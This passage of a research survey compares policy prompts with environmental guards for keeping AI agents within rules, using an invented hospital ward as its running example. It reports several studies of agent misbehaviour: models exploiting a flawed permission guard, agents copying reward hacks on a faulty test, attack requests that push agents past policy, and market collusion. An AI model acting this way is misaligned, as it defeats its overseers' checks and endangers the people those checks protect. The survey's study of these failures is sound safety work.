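The case for building norms into the environment rests largely on the claim that these norms hold whatever the agents are like. Sanctions do not fit this claim well because, as Anagnou and Salge point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), they work only on agents with a stake in what they could lose. Guards fit it better because they can stop a forbidden act without changing the agent.

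A simple formula shows what independence requires. Let a be the share of tasks in which an agent attempts a forbidden act, and m the share of those tasks in which an attempt gets past the guard. The share of tasks that end in a violation is then

v = a × m

If a policy prompt is the only safeguard, nothing blocks attempted violations, so m is 1 and v equals a. A perfect guard makes both m and v zero for every agent. Between these extremes, v depends on the agents, because some attempt more violations and some are better at finding gaps in the guard.

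Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) observe that earlier researchers asserted independence as a feature of their designs and at most verified it formally. Their paper, *Where Reliability Lives*, and another from August 2026 tested it by experiment.

### Two ways to reach zero violations

The other study, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), comes from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. In its task, an organisation called Alpha owns a confidential document and needs a specialist to work on it. A planning agent at Alpha, one of three roles in the task, decides whether to send the document to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta. The document may go to Beta only if Alpha approves the transfer or has authorised the removal of the sensitive content.

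Sending the document to Beta earned the planner 10 points, or 9 if it asked for approval first. The internal route earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the version, so the incentive to break the rule varied. The planner could take up to six actions and could try something else after a refusal. There were 96 scenarios, which combined six fields of work, four payoffs for the internal route and four types of situation. Four models played each scenario under each of six treatments, giving 384 episodes per treatment.

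| Treatment | Information for the planner | Guard | Violations, of 384 | Tasks completed within the rules, of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | Nothing about the restriction | None | 46 | 332 |
| Concise prompt | A brief rule | None | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | The rule, what does not lift it, and what to do instead | None | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt with permission | A detailed rule and the document's original permission | None | 7 | 359 |
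| Label guard | A guard checks the document's current permission label | Checks that label, which can change | 22 | 358 |
| Provenance guard | A guard checks the document's original permission | Checks that permission and any authorised changes to it | 0 | 367 |

Provenance here means the record of where a permission came from and what has legitimately changed it.

No violations occurred under either the detailed prompt or the provenance guard. Under the detailed prompt, the planner never attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the provenance guard, it attempted one in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those episodes, the planner then found a permitted route and finished the task, but it did not finish the task in the other seven. In the formula, the prompt reduced a to zero and the guard m.

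Neither the guard nor the prompt allowed any violations, but the guard's result is more reassuring for a hospital because the planner tried to break the rule in 51 episodes and failed each time. The prompt's result depends on how these four models respond to one particular text. In a separate test with three equivalent phrasings of the task, violations occurred in 1.7% of episodes with the detailed prompt and in none with the provenance guard. A version of the detailed prompt that included the document's original permission had seven violations. Even zero violations in 384 episodes is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of almost 1%, or about one violation a day on a ward with 100 orders a day.

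### The guard that checked the wrong thing

The label guard worked as its designer specified. It checked the document's current permission label and blocked the transfer if the label forbade it. But in a quarter of the scenarios, ordinary processing could change the label even though nobody with the authority to do so had lifted the restriction. All 22 violations under the label guard occurred in these scenarios, in which the provenance guard allowed none.

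This flaw made the rule's effectiveness depend on the agents again. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. A hospital that had tested the label guard only with the last two models would have thought it was sound. In eight of the 32 episodes where the label guard blocked at least one attempt, the planner went on to commit a violation.

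The experiment tested whether models would use a flaw in the guard without being told to look for one, and some did. But the planner knew which label the guard checked, and might have found the flaw less often without that information. Abdullah X built the flaw in deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often real guards have such flaws.

In the hospital example, the drawer's lock should check for the pharmacist agent's signed entry and for any later entry that withdraws it. If several programs can set the order record's status field to "approved" and the lock relies on that field, a fault in any of those programs could open the drawer.

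The study cannot show whether prompts or guards work better in general, as Abdullah X acknowledges. The detailed prompt explained that ordinary processing does not lift the restriction, but the planner facing the label guard was not told this. A cleaner comparison would give every planner the same text and change only the guard. The study also tests less interaction than its three roles suggest. The software marked the task complete as soon as a suitable specialist received it, so only the planner made decisions.

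### When agents know the limit

A second POLIS experiment shows that a limit can influence agents even when the software enforces it as intended. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and each requested an amount. The software reduced any request above 30 to 30. Only some agents knew the limit.

Abdullah X studied agents that needed less than 30 units. When the agents' goal was the whole group's welfare, telling them about the 30-unit limit raised the number that asked for exactly 30 from 2 to 16 out of 256. When each agent's goal was its own payoff, the number rose from 0 to 7. The limit was the same throughout, so the difference came from disclosing it. Both numbers fell to zero when the prompt also explained briefly that 30 was a maximum, not a target, and that agents should ask for no more than their work required.

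The software could not have achieved this by itself, because it had no way to tell a real need for 30 units from an inflated request. A similar problem could arise if the hospital's order form displayed a drug's maximum dose. The limit would still stop an overdose, but the prescribing agent might start prescribing doses near the maximum for patients who need less. Adding an instruction to prescribe the lowest effective dose would then help.

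### One institution with different agents

Marsden and colleagues tested the independence claim in a simulated mining settlement, first by changing the institution while keeping the agents the same, then by doing the reverse. The agents draw water, dig ore and carry it to a store. Software checks every act they attempt against the state of the simulated world, then either records it in a permanent ledger or rejects it with a reason.

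In the first set of experiments, a tribunal decided why parts of the mine had collapsed. Saboteurs cut the supports at night, and the collapse followed days later. If people already believed that a mine face was failing, the tribunal did not examine it closely, so it could miss the saboteurs' tool marks and blame an innocent worker. This happened because the institution stored each new warning without the reading it replaced, so a sudden alarm looked the same as an old one.

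The repair was a single rule that kept the earlier reading with each warning. Over 107 verdicts about sabotaged faces, the results changed as follows:

| Verdict | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified sabotage | 35 | 75 |
| Left the collapse unexplained | 28 | 28 |
| Accused an innocent worker | 44 | 4 |

The agents were the same simple programs in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the institution. The tribunal left as many collapses unexplained as before, so it had not become more cautious.

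The researchers also damaged the repaired rule to see whether anyone would notice. When only half of the warnings kept their earlier reading, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102 verdicts. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, and one routine measure of the quality of its evidence improved. The only clear sign of the damage was that the number of alarms the tribunal classed as sudden fell from 35 to zero. The hospital should therefore monitor the lock's checks as well as the number of doses it releases. If the lock normally refuses a few requests a week for lack of approval and then refuses none for a month, someone should test it.

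In the second set of experiments, the researchers kept the institution fixed and tracked five properties that it was meant to guarantee:

- There is only one accepted history.
- The institution refuses every invalid act and gives a reason.
- Agents can recover their duties from the institution's records alone.
- The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

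They then interfered with the agents in several ways.

| Change to the agents | Effect on their behaviour |
|---|---|
| Removing the filter on what they remember | Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts fell from about 17 to 6 per run |
| Shutting them down in the middle of a task | They learned their duties again from the institution and resumed accepted work 20 game-minutes after the shutdown |
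| Replacing them with a language model | Accepted acts in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429 |
| Giving them a false report from a source they trusted | Each run had roughly 900 futile attempts to act on it |

All five properties held every time. The false report led to 5,455 attempts that the institution had to judge, and it refused them all. The replacement agents, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, made 2,581 claims that they had completed a duty, none of them false.

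That last result is weaker than it sounds, because no agent made a false claim and so the check for false claims never had to reject one. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish this property from the other four, which the experiments did test.

They also discuss the objection that the result is trivial, since they designed the institution to have these properties. They answer that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, but still need to test whether the databases do so under load. This is a fair answer, because such tests can expose mistakes in the software. But the agents limited what these tests could show, because none had a goal that rewarded getting round the institution. The saboteurs avoided witnesses only because their script sent them out at night. No capable agent searched for an act that the ledger failed to check or for a way to alter the ledger.

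The study therefore supports independence for agents that are confused, misinformed, restarted or replaced. These cases include much of what worries the hospital, such as a dispensing agent that misreads a note or a vendor that changes its model overnight. The study does not cover a capable agent that has a reason to open the drawer and looks for a way to do it.

### Why a policy prompt worked in POLIS and failed in the Cournot market

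A detailed policy prompt ended violations in POLIS, but a prompt against collusion made no reliable difference in the Cournot market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Several differences between the prompts and between the tasks may explain these results.

In POLIS, the planner lost little by obeying, since it earned 9 points instead of 10 if it asked for approval. In the Cournot market, each firm had instructions to "maximise long-run profit", and dividing the market could raise the profits of both. The prompt against collusion did little to ease the conflict between this goal and the ban. It followed the list of forbidden practices with an instruction to choose the quantities that would maximise the firm's own profit, which was the goal that had made collusion attractive.

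The forbidden act was also much clearer in POLIS, where a document either goes to Beta without authorisation or does not. Dividing a market is a matter of degree, and some specialisation was normal even without collusion. The market prompt did not specify how much was too much, so a model could have specialised heavily while believing that it was competing fairly. The POLIS prompt also listed permitted alternatives, such as the internal route or a request for approval.

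Finally, the Cournot firms had time to settle into a pattern. They could see up to 30 past rounds and kept notes on what had worked, whereas each POLIS episode started afresh and lasted at most six actions. A record of past decisions can affect a model even without a rival to coordinate with. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations* (2026) gave 13 models queues of ten items in which the seventh was off limits, for example a file that someone was legally required to keep. A correct decision about a similar-looking item earlier in the queue could lead a model to mishandle the restricted one. The task instructions did not state the restriction, so the experiment did not test policy prompts.

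These explanations are plausible but unproven. The two studies had no model in common, and neither separately varied the incentives, the clarity of the rule and the number of rounds. Okamoto and colleagues came closer to separating such factors in their test of purchasing assistants. They varied the wording and the pressure while keeping the task the same. Gemma 4 31B complied every time when told in the prompt that the company must use certified suppliers, but only 32% of the time when told just that a regulation on such purchases existed. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with either wording.

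When the prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned a small fine, a message about a pressing deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. The researchers then added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, but no other model complied more than 45% of the time. Hospital staff often face pressing deadlines, so a prompt that works in a test without time pressure may fail on a busy ward.

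POLIS also included no attempts to trick the planner. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with requests that an attacker had written to make them break a policy, such as a limit on money transfers. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden actions in more than 98% of these episodes when it did not know the policy, and in 13–15% when the policy was in its prompt. Even the lower rate is far too high for an agent controlling access to a drug cabinet. Including the policy also led the model to reject about 9% of legitimate requests.

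### Guards that can misjudge

Shang and colleagues also trained a language model to act as a guard. It let violations through in about 8% of the attack episodes, which is better than the prompt but far from zero. So a rule can be built into the environment and still depend on a model's judgement. The independence claim is strongest for guards that make an exact comparison, such as looking for a signed approval. Shang and colleagues also see no need for a trained guard where complete checks of this kind are available.

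The two safeguards could work together. If a prompt reduced violations to 15% of attacks and the guard then missed 8% of those, about 1.2% of attacks would succeed. The real figure would probably be higher, because attacks that get past the agent may also tend to get past the guard.

Exact rules can have gaps too, especially if a language model writes them. *NOMOS* (2026), which studies rules extracted from written policies, cites an earlier test on agents that control physical devices, in which rules written by a language model had a precision of about 96% and a recall of 71%. Roughly, the rules raised few false alarms but missed almost three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

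There is also some direct evidence against expecting much from guards. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested enforcement checks on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect. This may be because agents rarely attempt the acts that a guard covers, in which case a in the formula is already close to zero and the guard has little left to prevent. A hospital might still want the guard to stop the rare attempt that would kill a patient, but it should not expect the guard to improve ordinary work.

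### What only the agents can do

The best argument for putting norms inside agents is that nobody can write a guard for a situation they have not foreseen. Suppose a manufacturer announces that one batch of the opioid is ten times too strong. The hospital has no rule about recalled batches, so an order for that batch passes every check. The pharmacist agent could still prevent an overdose if it reads the announcement and puts patient safety ahead of finishing its queue. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions.

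Agents also do things that no guard observes. The prescribing agent might tell a doctor in conversation that a drug is safe for patients with kidney failure. If the doctor then gives the drug from an emergency kit, nothing passes through the order record or the lock. Even if software monitored the conversation, it would have to judge whether the advice was sound. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends exact enforcement wherever a policy has a precise definition, and accepts less certain methods for vague policies, such as a ban on flattering the user.

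The agents also affect what happens after a refusal. In the mining settlement, the original agents kept trying to use a resource that another agent had reserved, about 41 times per run. The language-model agents tried between one and three times and then stopped. The institution refused the invalid attempts in both cases. On a ward, though, a dispensing agent that repeats a refused request all night leaves the patient in pain, while one that alerts a nurse may get the order approved within minutes.

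The false report in the settlement shows the same division of labour. The institution kept the false claim out of the official history but could not stop agents from wasting time on it. Agents that the researchers had set to distrust the source made no futile attempts.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A guard checks one act at a time, but other agents may learn from an attempt even if the guard rejects it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, and an automatic check accepted any code that passed a set of tests. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report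 the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent's prompt included the same rule against cheating, which worked fairly well for single agents but failed once the environment appeared to allow cheating.

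Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheating rate still rose to 34% (59 of 172) among agents who then saw a cheat in the record. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Any cheat, accepted or rejected, also shows agents a method that works. This second effect may be unusually strong in these experiments because honest code could never pass the faulty test. Agents that can succeed honestly may have less reason to copy. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than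 of how often it begins.

Cheating can begin without an example, however. Telling single agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 out of 68 to cheat. Among agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 out of 68 cheated. As with the limit of 30 units in POLIS, a true statement about how the environment works changed what the agents did.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents in the network posted warnings, compared with 30% without warnings. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning from an honest teammate if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

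Bad habits could spread through the ward's shared order record in the same way. Suppose one pharmacist agent discovers that the software accepts an approval as long as the agent has opened the kidney results, even if the agent ignores them. Other pharmacist agents that can see its work might copy the shortcut. The hospital could keep rejected and disputed approvals in an audit log that only reviewers can read, and show agents only the entries they need. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops other agents from copying it, so the hospital would have to check this itself.

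One model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not need such protection. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the environment had accepted. In those cases, the agent's own adherence to the rule was the only safeguard left. This is strong evidence that norms inside agents are worth having, although it comes from one model and one kind of task.

### Stronger models

Most of the other results come from smaller or older models, such as GPT-5 Mini in the Cournot market, and the settlement study tested only one language model. Besides its four main models, POLIS tested Qwen3 235B, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the scenarios with the sharpest conflict. Again, no violations occurred with the detailed prompt or the provenance guard. The label guard let violations through in 13.9% of episodes overall, and in 25% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

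Much stronger models now exist. Their better training may lower a, as the record of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests, but their greater skill may raise m, because they can find gaps that weaker agents miss. Before relying on its lock, the hospital could give a strong model access to an isolated copy of the order record and the drawer's software, and reward it for opening the drawer without an approval. Neither POLIS nor the settlement study included such a test.

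## Who may change the rules and how decisions are challenged

An agent locked out of the drawer could still open it if it could change the rule that the lock applies. The hospital therefore needs norms that determine who may add, suspend or repeal a rule, and by what procedure. The law typically regulates its own changes too, as Governatori and Rotolo note in *Changing Legal Systems*.

### Rules for changing rules

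In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker use count-as rules to determine which rule changes are valid. For example, a majority vote counts as a change in the law if the voters make up the government. If the vote does not meet the conditions for a change, the old rules stay in force.

The hospital could decide that a document counts as a rule change if the heads of pharmacy and nursing have both signed it. No software agent would be able to approve a change. A faulty rule can harm patients before two department heads have time to meet, so the pharmacist on duty might be allowed to suspend any rule for up to 24 hours, except the two-signature requirement. That requirement needs at least as much protection as the rules it covers, because otherwise one person could first reduce it to one signature and then change everything else alone.

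Some rule changes contradict themselves. Suppose the two heads abolish their own power to change rules and backdate the abolition to last month. They then had no power to change rules when they signed, so the abolition is invalid and they had the power after all. King and colleagues avoid this paradox by having the software leave out self-contradictory changes while keeping as many of the others as possible. The hospital could more simply forbid backdating changes to the rule that gives the heads this power.

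A new rule can also leave it unclear which old rule it replaces. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one rule makes Brasilia the capital of Brazil and another puts the federal administration in the capital. A new rule then puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. It conflicts with the two old rules together but with neither alone, so lawyers could drop either old rule or both.

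Each change to the rules should name the rules it repeals or amends. For example, a hospital ward might have one rule that codeine counts as an opioid and another that every opioid order needs a check. If the hospital then exempts codeine from checks, a programmer might resolve the conflict by deleting the first rule. Other rules about opioids would then stop applying to codeine, such as one that requires nurses to count the stock after each shift.

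### An order caught between two versions

Suppose the hospital cuts the time limit for checking an order from 30 minutes to 15 at 10:20. An order from 10:00 is still waiting to be checked. Under the new limit, it would have been due at 10:15, five minutes before the change. The table shows when this order and two others would be due under three ways of making the change.

| When the new limit applies | Order from 10:00 | Order from 10:15 | Order from 10:25 |
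|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, to all open orders | 10:15, so already late | 10:30 | 10:40 |
| From 11:00, to all orders open then | 10:30 | 10:45 | 10:55 |
| Immediately, but only to new orders | 10:30 | 10:45 | 10:40 |

If the change takes effect immediately, the software records a violation at 10:20 and suspends the oldest order. The pharmacist agent has broken a deadline it could not have known about, and the patient has to wait longer because of a rule meant to shorten the wait.

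Delaying the change gives the agent's vendor 40 minutes to prepare. An order from 10:40 that is still open at 11:00 will immediately count as late, but this is fairer because the vendor had notice. Until the change takes effect, patients may still wait up to 30 minutes for a check.

If the limit applies only to new orders, nobody is late without warning, but the order from 10:25 is due before the one from 10:15. An agent that works through its queue by deadline would check the newer order first.

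A transitional rule can avoid these problems. Each open order could be due at its old deadline or 15 minutes after the change, whichever is earlier. The three orders would then be due at 10:30, 10:35 and 10:40, in the order they arrived, and none would be late when the change took effect.

Without such a rule, the outcome depends on when the software calculates due times. The hospital's original rules store a due time when an order arrives, so changing "30" to "15" affects only new orders. If the software instead recalculated due times from the current rule, the same edit would immediately make the oldest order late.

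King and colleagues provide a way to block unfair backdating. In their model, each rule change creates a new version of the institution with its own account of the past, and the change's validity can depend on how the new account compares with the old one. For instance, a change may be valid only if it does not criminalize anyone who was innocent under the previous version. If the hospital backdated the 15-minute limit to 10:00, the new version would contain a violation at 10:15 that the old one did not, so a similar condition would make the change invalid.

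Maranhão and colleagues explain that repealing a rule usually affects only later events, so the old rule may still apply to earlier ones. Annulling a rule instead cancels its effects, sometimes from the day it began. Suppose someone without authority entered the 15-minute limit on Monday, and by Wednesday the pharmacist agent had violated it 12 times. If the hospital repeals the limit, those violations still count towards a suspension, but if it annuls the limit from the start, they do not.

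Gómez-Sebastià, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, in *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*, want monitors to handle both operations while the system runs, as well as new norms that apply to the future or the past. Even annulment changes only official facts. It can clear the agent's record, but patients will still have spent time in pain while their orders were suspended.

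### Revising rules from data

The hospital also needs a way to find out whether 15 minutes is a better limit than 30. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues developed a method that proposes new norms from records of what agents have done (*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2022). They tested it on simulated traffic, where the objectives were short journeys and low emissions but the norms could refer only to things such as a vehicle's type, speed and position.

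The method revises prohibitions with three parts: a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline. For example, once a car enters the second kilometre of a highway, it must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A revision takes four steps:

1. A monitor records each vehicle's journey as a series of states.
2. A person or program outside the method labels each journey as good or bad. In the experiment, a good journey took less than 450 seconds and kept the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions below 100 grams per second.
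3. The method generates variants of the current norm by making its parts more or less specific. A variant may forbid fewer journeys, more journeys or different ones.
4. It chooses the variant with the highest accuracy, which is the share of journeys on which the norm and the label agree.

accuracy = (good journeys allowed + bad journeys forbidden) / (all journeys)

The method doesn't look for a perfect norm, because *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proved that finding one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

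Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with a randomly generated norm and 1,500 vehicles, a quarter of which ignored the norm. The original norms were 54% accurate on average. Average accuracy rose to 56% when the method could only weaken the norms, 75% when it could only strengthen them, and 78% when it could alter them in any direction.

The improvement was much smaller on journeys from new simulations with no norm in force, where the revised norms reached 59% and the originals 50%. This is a serious limitation because a new norm changes how agents behave, but the data used to choose it come from their behaviour under the old one.

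Past data can even lead to the wrong revision. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so strict that it causes a traffic jam. Every driver obeys it and every journey is bad, so the method can only produce a stricter limit, although letting people drive faster may be the remedy. The researchers suggest collecting data under different norms, or under none. This is safe in a highway simulation, but a hospital can't suspend its opioid rules to collect data.

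A system that revises its own rules may also optimise them for whatever it can measure. Suppose the hospital labels an order as good if the pharmacist agent checked it within 15 minutes and nobody reported any harm. An unreported overdose would then count as good if the check was on time. Orders that required a call to the doctor would often take longer to check, so the system might propose forbidding those calls.

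Accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 leads to a fatal overdose. A norm that forbids nothing is right about the other 9,999 and has an accuracy of 99.99%. A norm that prevents the overdose but also blocks ten harmless orders has an accuracy of 99.9%, so the method would favor the norm that forbids nothing. The hospital could give deaths more weight, but someone would have to decide how many delayed doses are acceptable to prevent one death.

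Such a method is therefore better used to suggest rules than to enact them. The heads of pharmacy and nursing could run a proposed rule alongside the current one for a month, without letting it control the drawer, and examine every order for which the two rules gave different results.

### Computational legalism

A good procedure for changing rules does not help a patient for whom the current rule produces the wrong decision tonight. The legal scholar Laurence Diver bases a broader objection to rules in code on this kind of problem. *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* contrasts legality, in which citizens have some part in making rules and can dispute what they mean, with legalism, in which rules are simply commands to follow.

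Diver argues that a legal rule has to be interpreted in the context of each case, because its author cannot determine in advance how people will understand it. The vagueness of ordinary language is useful because it leaves room for interpretation. Self-executing code puts the programmer's earlier interpretation into effect before any human has interpreted the rule for the case at hand, so anyone who disagrees can object only afterwards. Sileno (2023), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who writes that code-driven law folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke".

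In *Digisprudence* (2022), Diver calls this computational legalism, "an extreme species of unreflective rule-following" that code can easily impose on people. This could happen on the ward with the software the hospital considered earlier, which recalculates the safe dose from a patient's weight and kidney function and rejects any approval above it. A patient who has taken opioids for cancer pain for years may need a dose that would kill most people. A human pharmacist would account for this tolerance, but the software has no field for it and would keep the drawer shut.

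Diver identifies several features that make code legalistic and proposes a design principle to counter each one.

| Feature of code | Example on the ward | Diver's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| It applies hard-edged rules without interpretation | The software ignores the patient's tolerance | Choice |
| It is opaque | The nurse sees only the word "refused" | Transparency about the rule's origin, purpose and operation |
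| It takes effect immediately | The drawer stays shut before anyone can object | Delay |
| It is hard to change | Nobody on the night shift can correct the rule | Oversight |

Contestability, meaning that people can challenge what the code does, is the overall aim.

Diver is mainly concerned with citizens, and a software agent has no comparable claim to a hearing. The patients, nurses and doctors affected by the agent's orders do have such a claim, so Diver's objection applies to the ward. But some of the features Diver objects to are also the reason for having a lock. If anyone could get the drawer opened by arguing, an agent that writes persuasive notes could too.

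Postponing a decision while it is disputed is also harder here than in most legal settings. A tax office can postpone a demand for payment until the dispute is settled. The hospital has to either release or withhold the dose in the meantime, and either choice affects the patient before the dispute is over.

### Appeals and reasons

Sileno accepts much of this criticism but treats it as an engineering problem. Even a logically perfect program can apply the wrong rules or work from incomplete facts, so code does not provide the legal certainty its supporters expect. Adding principles of justice as further rules would not solve this, because nobody can be sure that any formal version of them is right, and lawmakers rarely state all their aims. Designers should expect mistakes at every level and build in ways for people to appeal and for competent authorities to overrule the software.

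To do this on the ward, the hospital would first publish the rules in plain language as well as in code. It must also decide which version prevails if they differ. Otherwise staff will probably follow the software. Diver gives the similar example of online benefits calculators, whose results people may treat as legally correct when they are not.

Each refusal should include the rule, its version and the facts the software used. A message such as "Refused: 30 mg ordered, limit 10 mg, based on weight and kidney function" would show the nurse that the software had not considered the patient's tolerance.

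The nurse or doctor could then appeal to a human pharmacist who did not write the rule and must answer within ten minutes. An appeal differs from the emergency override, which lets a nurse act first and explain later. The pharmacist's decision would apply to one dose, but three similar decisions might trigger a review of the rule. If appeals became as routine as overrides are in some hospitals, pharmacists might grant them without much thought, so frequent appeals should also prompt a review.

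The hospital should leave some norms to human judgement from the start, such as "prescribe the lowest effective dose". That dose depends on how a patient responds, and turning the norm into a fixed number would create more cases like the cancer patient's.

These measures answer much of Diver's objection when the software wrongly refuses a dose and the patient can safely wait ten minutes. They help less when it wrongly releases one, because nobody appeals against a dose they believe is correct, so someone has to question those decisions afterwards.

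### Agents that give accounts

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that software agents should take part in such inquiries by explaining their own actions and questioning those of others. They draw on research about accountability in politics, law and management. Suppose the pharmacist agent approved a normal dose for a patient whose kidneys had begun to fail, and the head of pharmacy wants to know why. The process would have four parts:

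1. Answerability: the agent has a duty to explain itself when the head of pharmacy asks. To do so, it must have recorded what it knew at the time, the options it considered, its reasons and the result.
2. Debate: she asks why it relied on yesterday's kidney result. It answers that the chart contained nothing newer. She asks the laboratory, which discovers that it filed today's result under another patient's name.
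3. Judgement: she decides whether the agent met the required standard. It followed every rule, so she finds no fault with it.
4. Remedy: the hospital treats the patient and considers compensation. It also adds a rule that the laboratory must confirm a patient's identity before it files a result.

Remedies can include sanctions, but as this case shows, a remedy may be necessary even when the agent is not at fault.

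A language model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. The head of pharmacy should therefore compare the agent's account with the access log, which shows whether the agent opened the kidney results. Cranefield and Oren propose tests of whether an agent's account soundly explains its observed behaviour.

They illustrate the process with an invented earthquake. A delivery robot takes a detour to let a rescue robot pass, meets an obstacle missing from its map, and arrives hours late while the wounded get worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that a norm allows this only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often.

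A few days later, several drones break down for lack of maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never consulted a technician, so a new norm requires this consultation. The scenario shows how an explanation can expose a bad norm, and how a hasty remedy can cause the next failure. In the scenario, the person who changes the rules is also answerable for the change. The scenario is fictional, so it does not show that real agents would give such useful answers.

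Inquiries also take time and tend to produce more rules. Cranefield and Oren point to universities, where past failures have led to ever more paperwork. Their example is a taxi that reaches the airport 31 minutes late. If the passenger missed an expensive flight, holding the driver to account may bring some compensation, but in many other cases an inquiry would not be worthwhile. Likewise, the ward's software can record a check that is one minute late without anyone holding an inquiry.

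### Who answers for a failure

An agent that can explain a decision may not be able to pay for the harm that decision causes. On the ward, a software company owns the pharmacist agent, the hospital pharmacy assigns its role, and another company might operate the order record and the lock. The table lists the suggested responsible parties for different failures.

| Failure | Who should answer |
|---|---|
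| The agent approves a dose without opening the kidney results | The agent's owner, using the agent's records |
| The lock opens although there is no approval | The operator of the record and the lock |
| Everyone follows a rule that allows a dangerous dose | The people who adopted the rule |
| The agent lacks laboratory data that its owner had asked for | The hospital |

The last case follows a principle that Cranefield and Oren attribute to Baldoni and colleagues. An agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and before accepting one it may state what resources it needs. If it accepts a goal after asking for too little, it is accountable for failing to achieve it. The hospital's contract could therefore require the vendor to list the data its agent needs to check an order safely.

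Several parties may still share the blame, for example when the agent misses a warning and the lock also fails. Researchers call this the problem of many hands. The RACI matrix, a common business tool, allows several people to be responsible for doing a task but makes only one accountable for it. The hospital could likewise make one person accountable for each norm, including whether the software applies it correctly.

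That person needs evidence from sources other than the party under investigation. The operator of the order record has a motive to hide faults in the lock, so someone else should hold a copy of the log. A patient should not have to work out which company caused an overdose before anyone responds. The hospital could answer to the patient first and then recover its costs from whichever company was at fault.

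## Use in organ allocation, reinsurance and other high-stakes work

The opioid ward is an invented example, but researchers have designed similar institutions for real work. Two of the most detailed designs, both research projects, are Carrel, for organ and tissue transplants, and a 2025 model for reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Organ allocation in the United States is a useful comparison because people there apply rules of this kind to real patients.

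### Carrel

Surgeons have to transplant a heart within four to five hours of removing it from the donor, and a kidney within 15 to 18. In Spain around 2002, hospitals and the national transplant organisation arranged transplants by telephone, and requests were becoming too numerous for their coordinators to handle. Vázquez-Salceda, Padget and colleagues (2002), in *Formalizing an Electronic Institution for the distribution of Human Tissues*, designed Carrel to take over much of the work for tissues such as corneas and bones, which keep for days or even years. A year later, Vázquez-Salceda, Cortés and colleagues, in *The organ allocation process*, extended it to organs. Both versions were written in ISLANDER as electronic institutions, in which agents meet in "rooms" with fixed protocols.

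A hospital that joins Carrel accepts several norms. Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, in *Extending CARREL's Architecture for Agents to Argue*, list three of them:

- The hospital makes all its organ offers and tissue requests through Carrel.
- It accepts the assignments that result.
- It reports any relevant event concerning the organs and tissues it receives.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues state that the agents representing hospitals inside Carrel cannot break its assignment rules. That is plausible inside the rooms, but a coordinator could still phone a colleague at another hospital with an offer, or fail to report that a transplant went wrong. Enforcing the first and third norms therefore also requires people to check what happens outside the rooms.

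Each agent's role determines which rooms it may enter.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Finder agent | Offers an organ or requests a tissue for a hospital |
| Contact agent | Answers for a hospital when an organ suits one of its patients |
| Information agent | Updates waiting lists and reports what became of each organ or tissue |
| Tissue bank notifier | Reports which tissues are available |
| Room managers | Run the protocol in each room |
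| Institution manager | Coordinates the room managers and logs all events |

An offer of a kidney would take the following path in the 2003 version:

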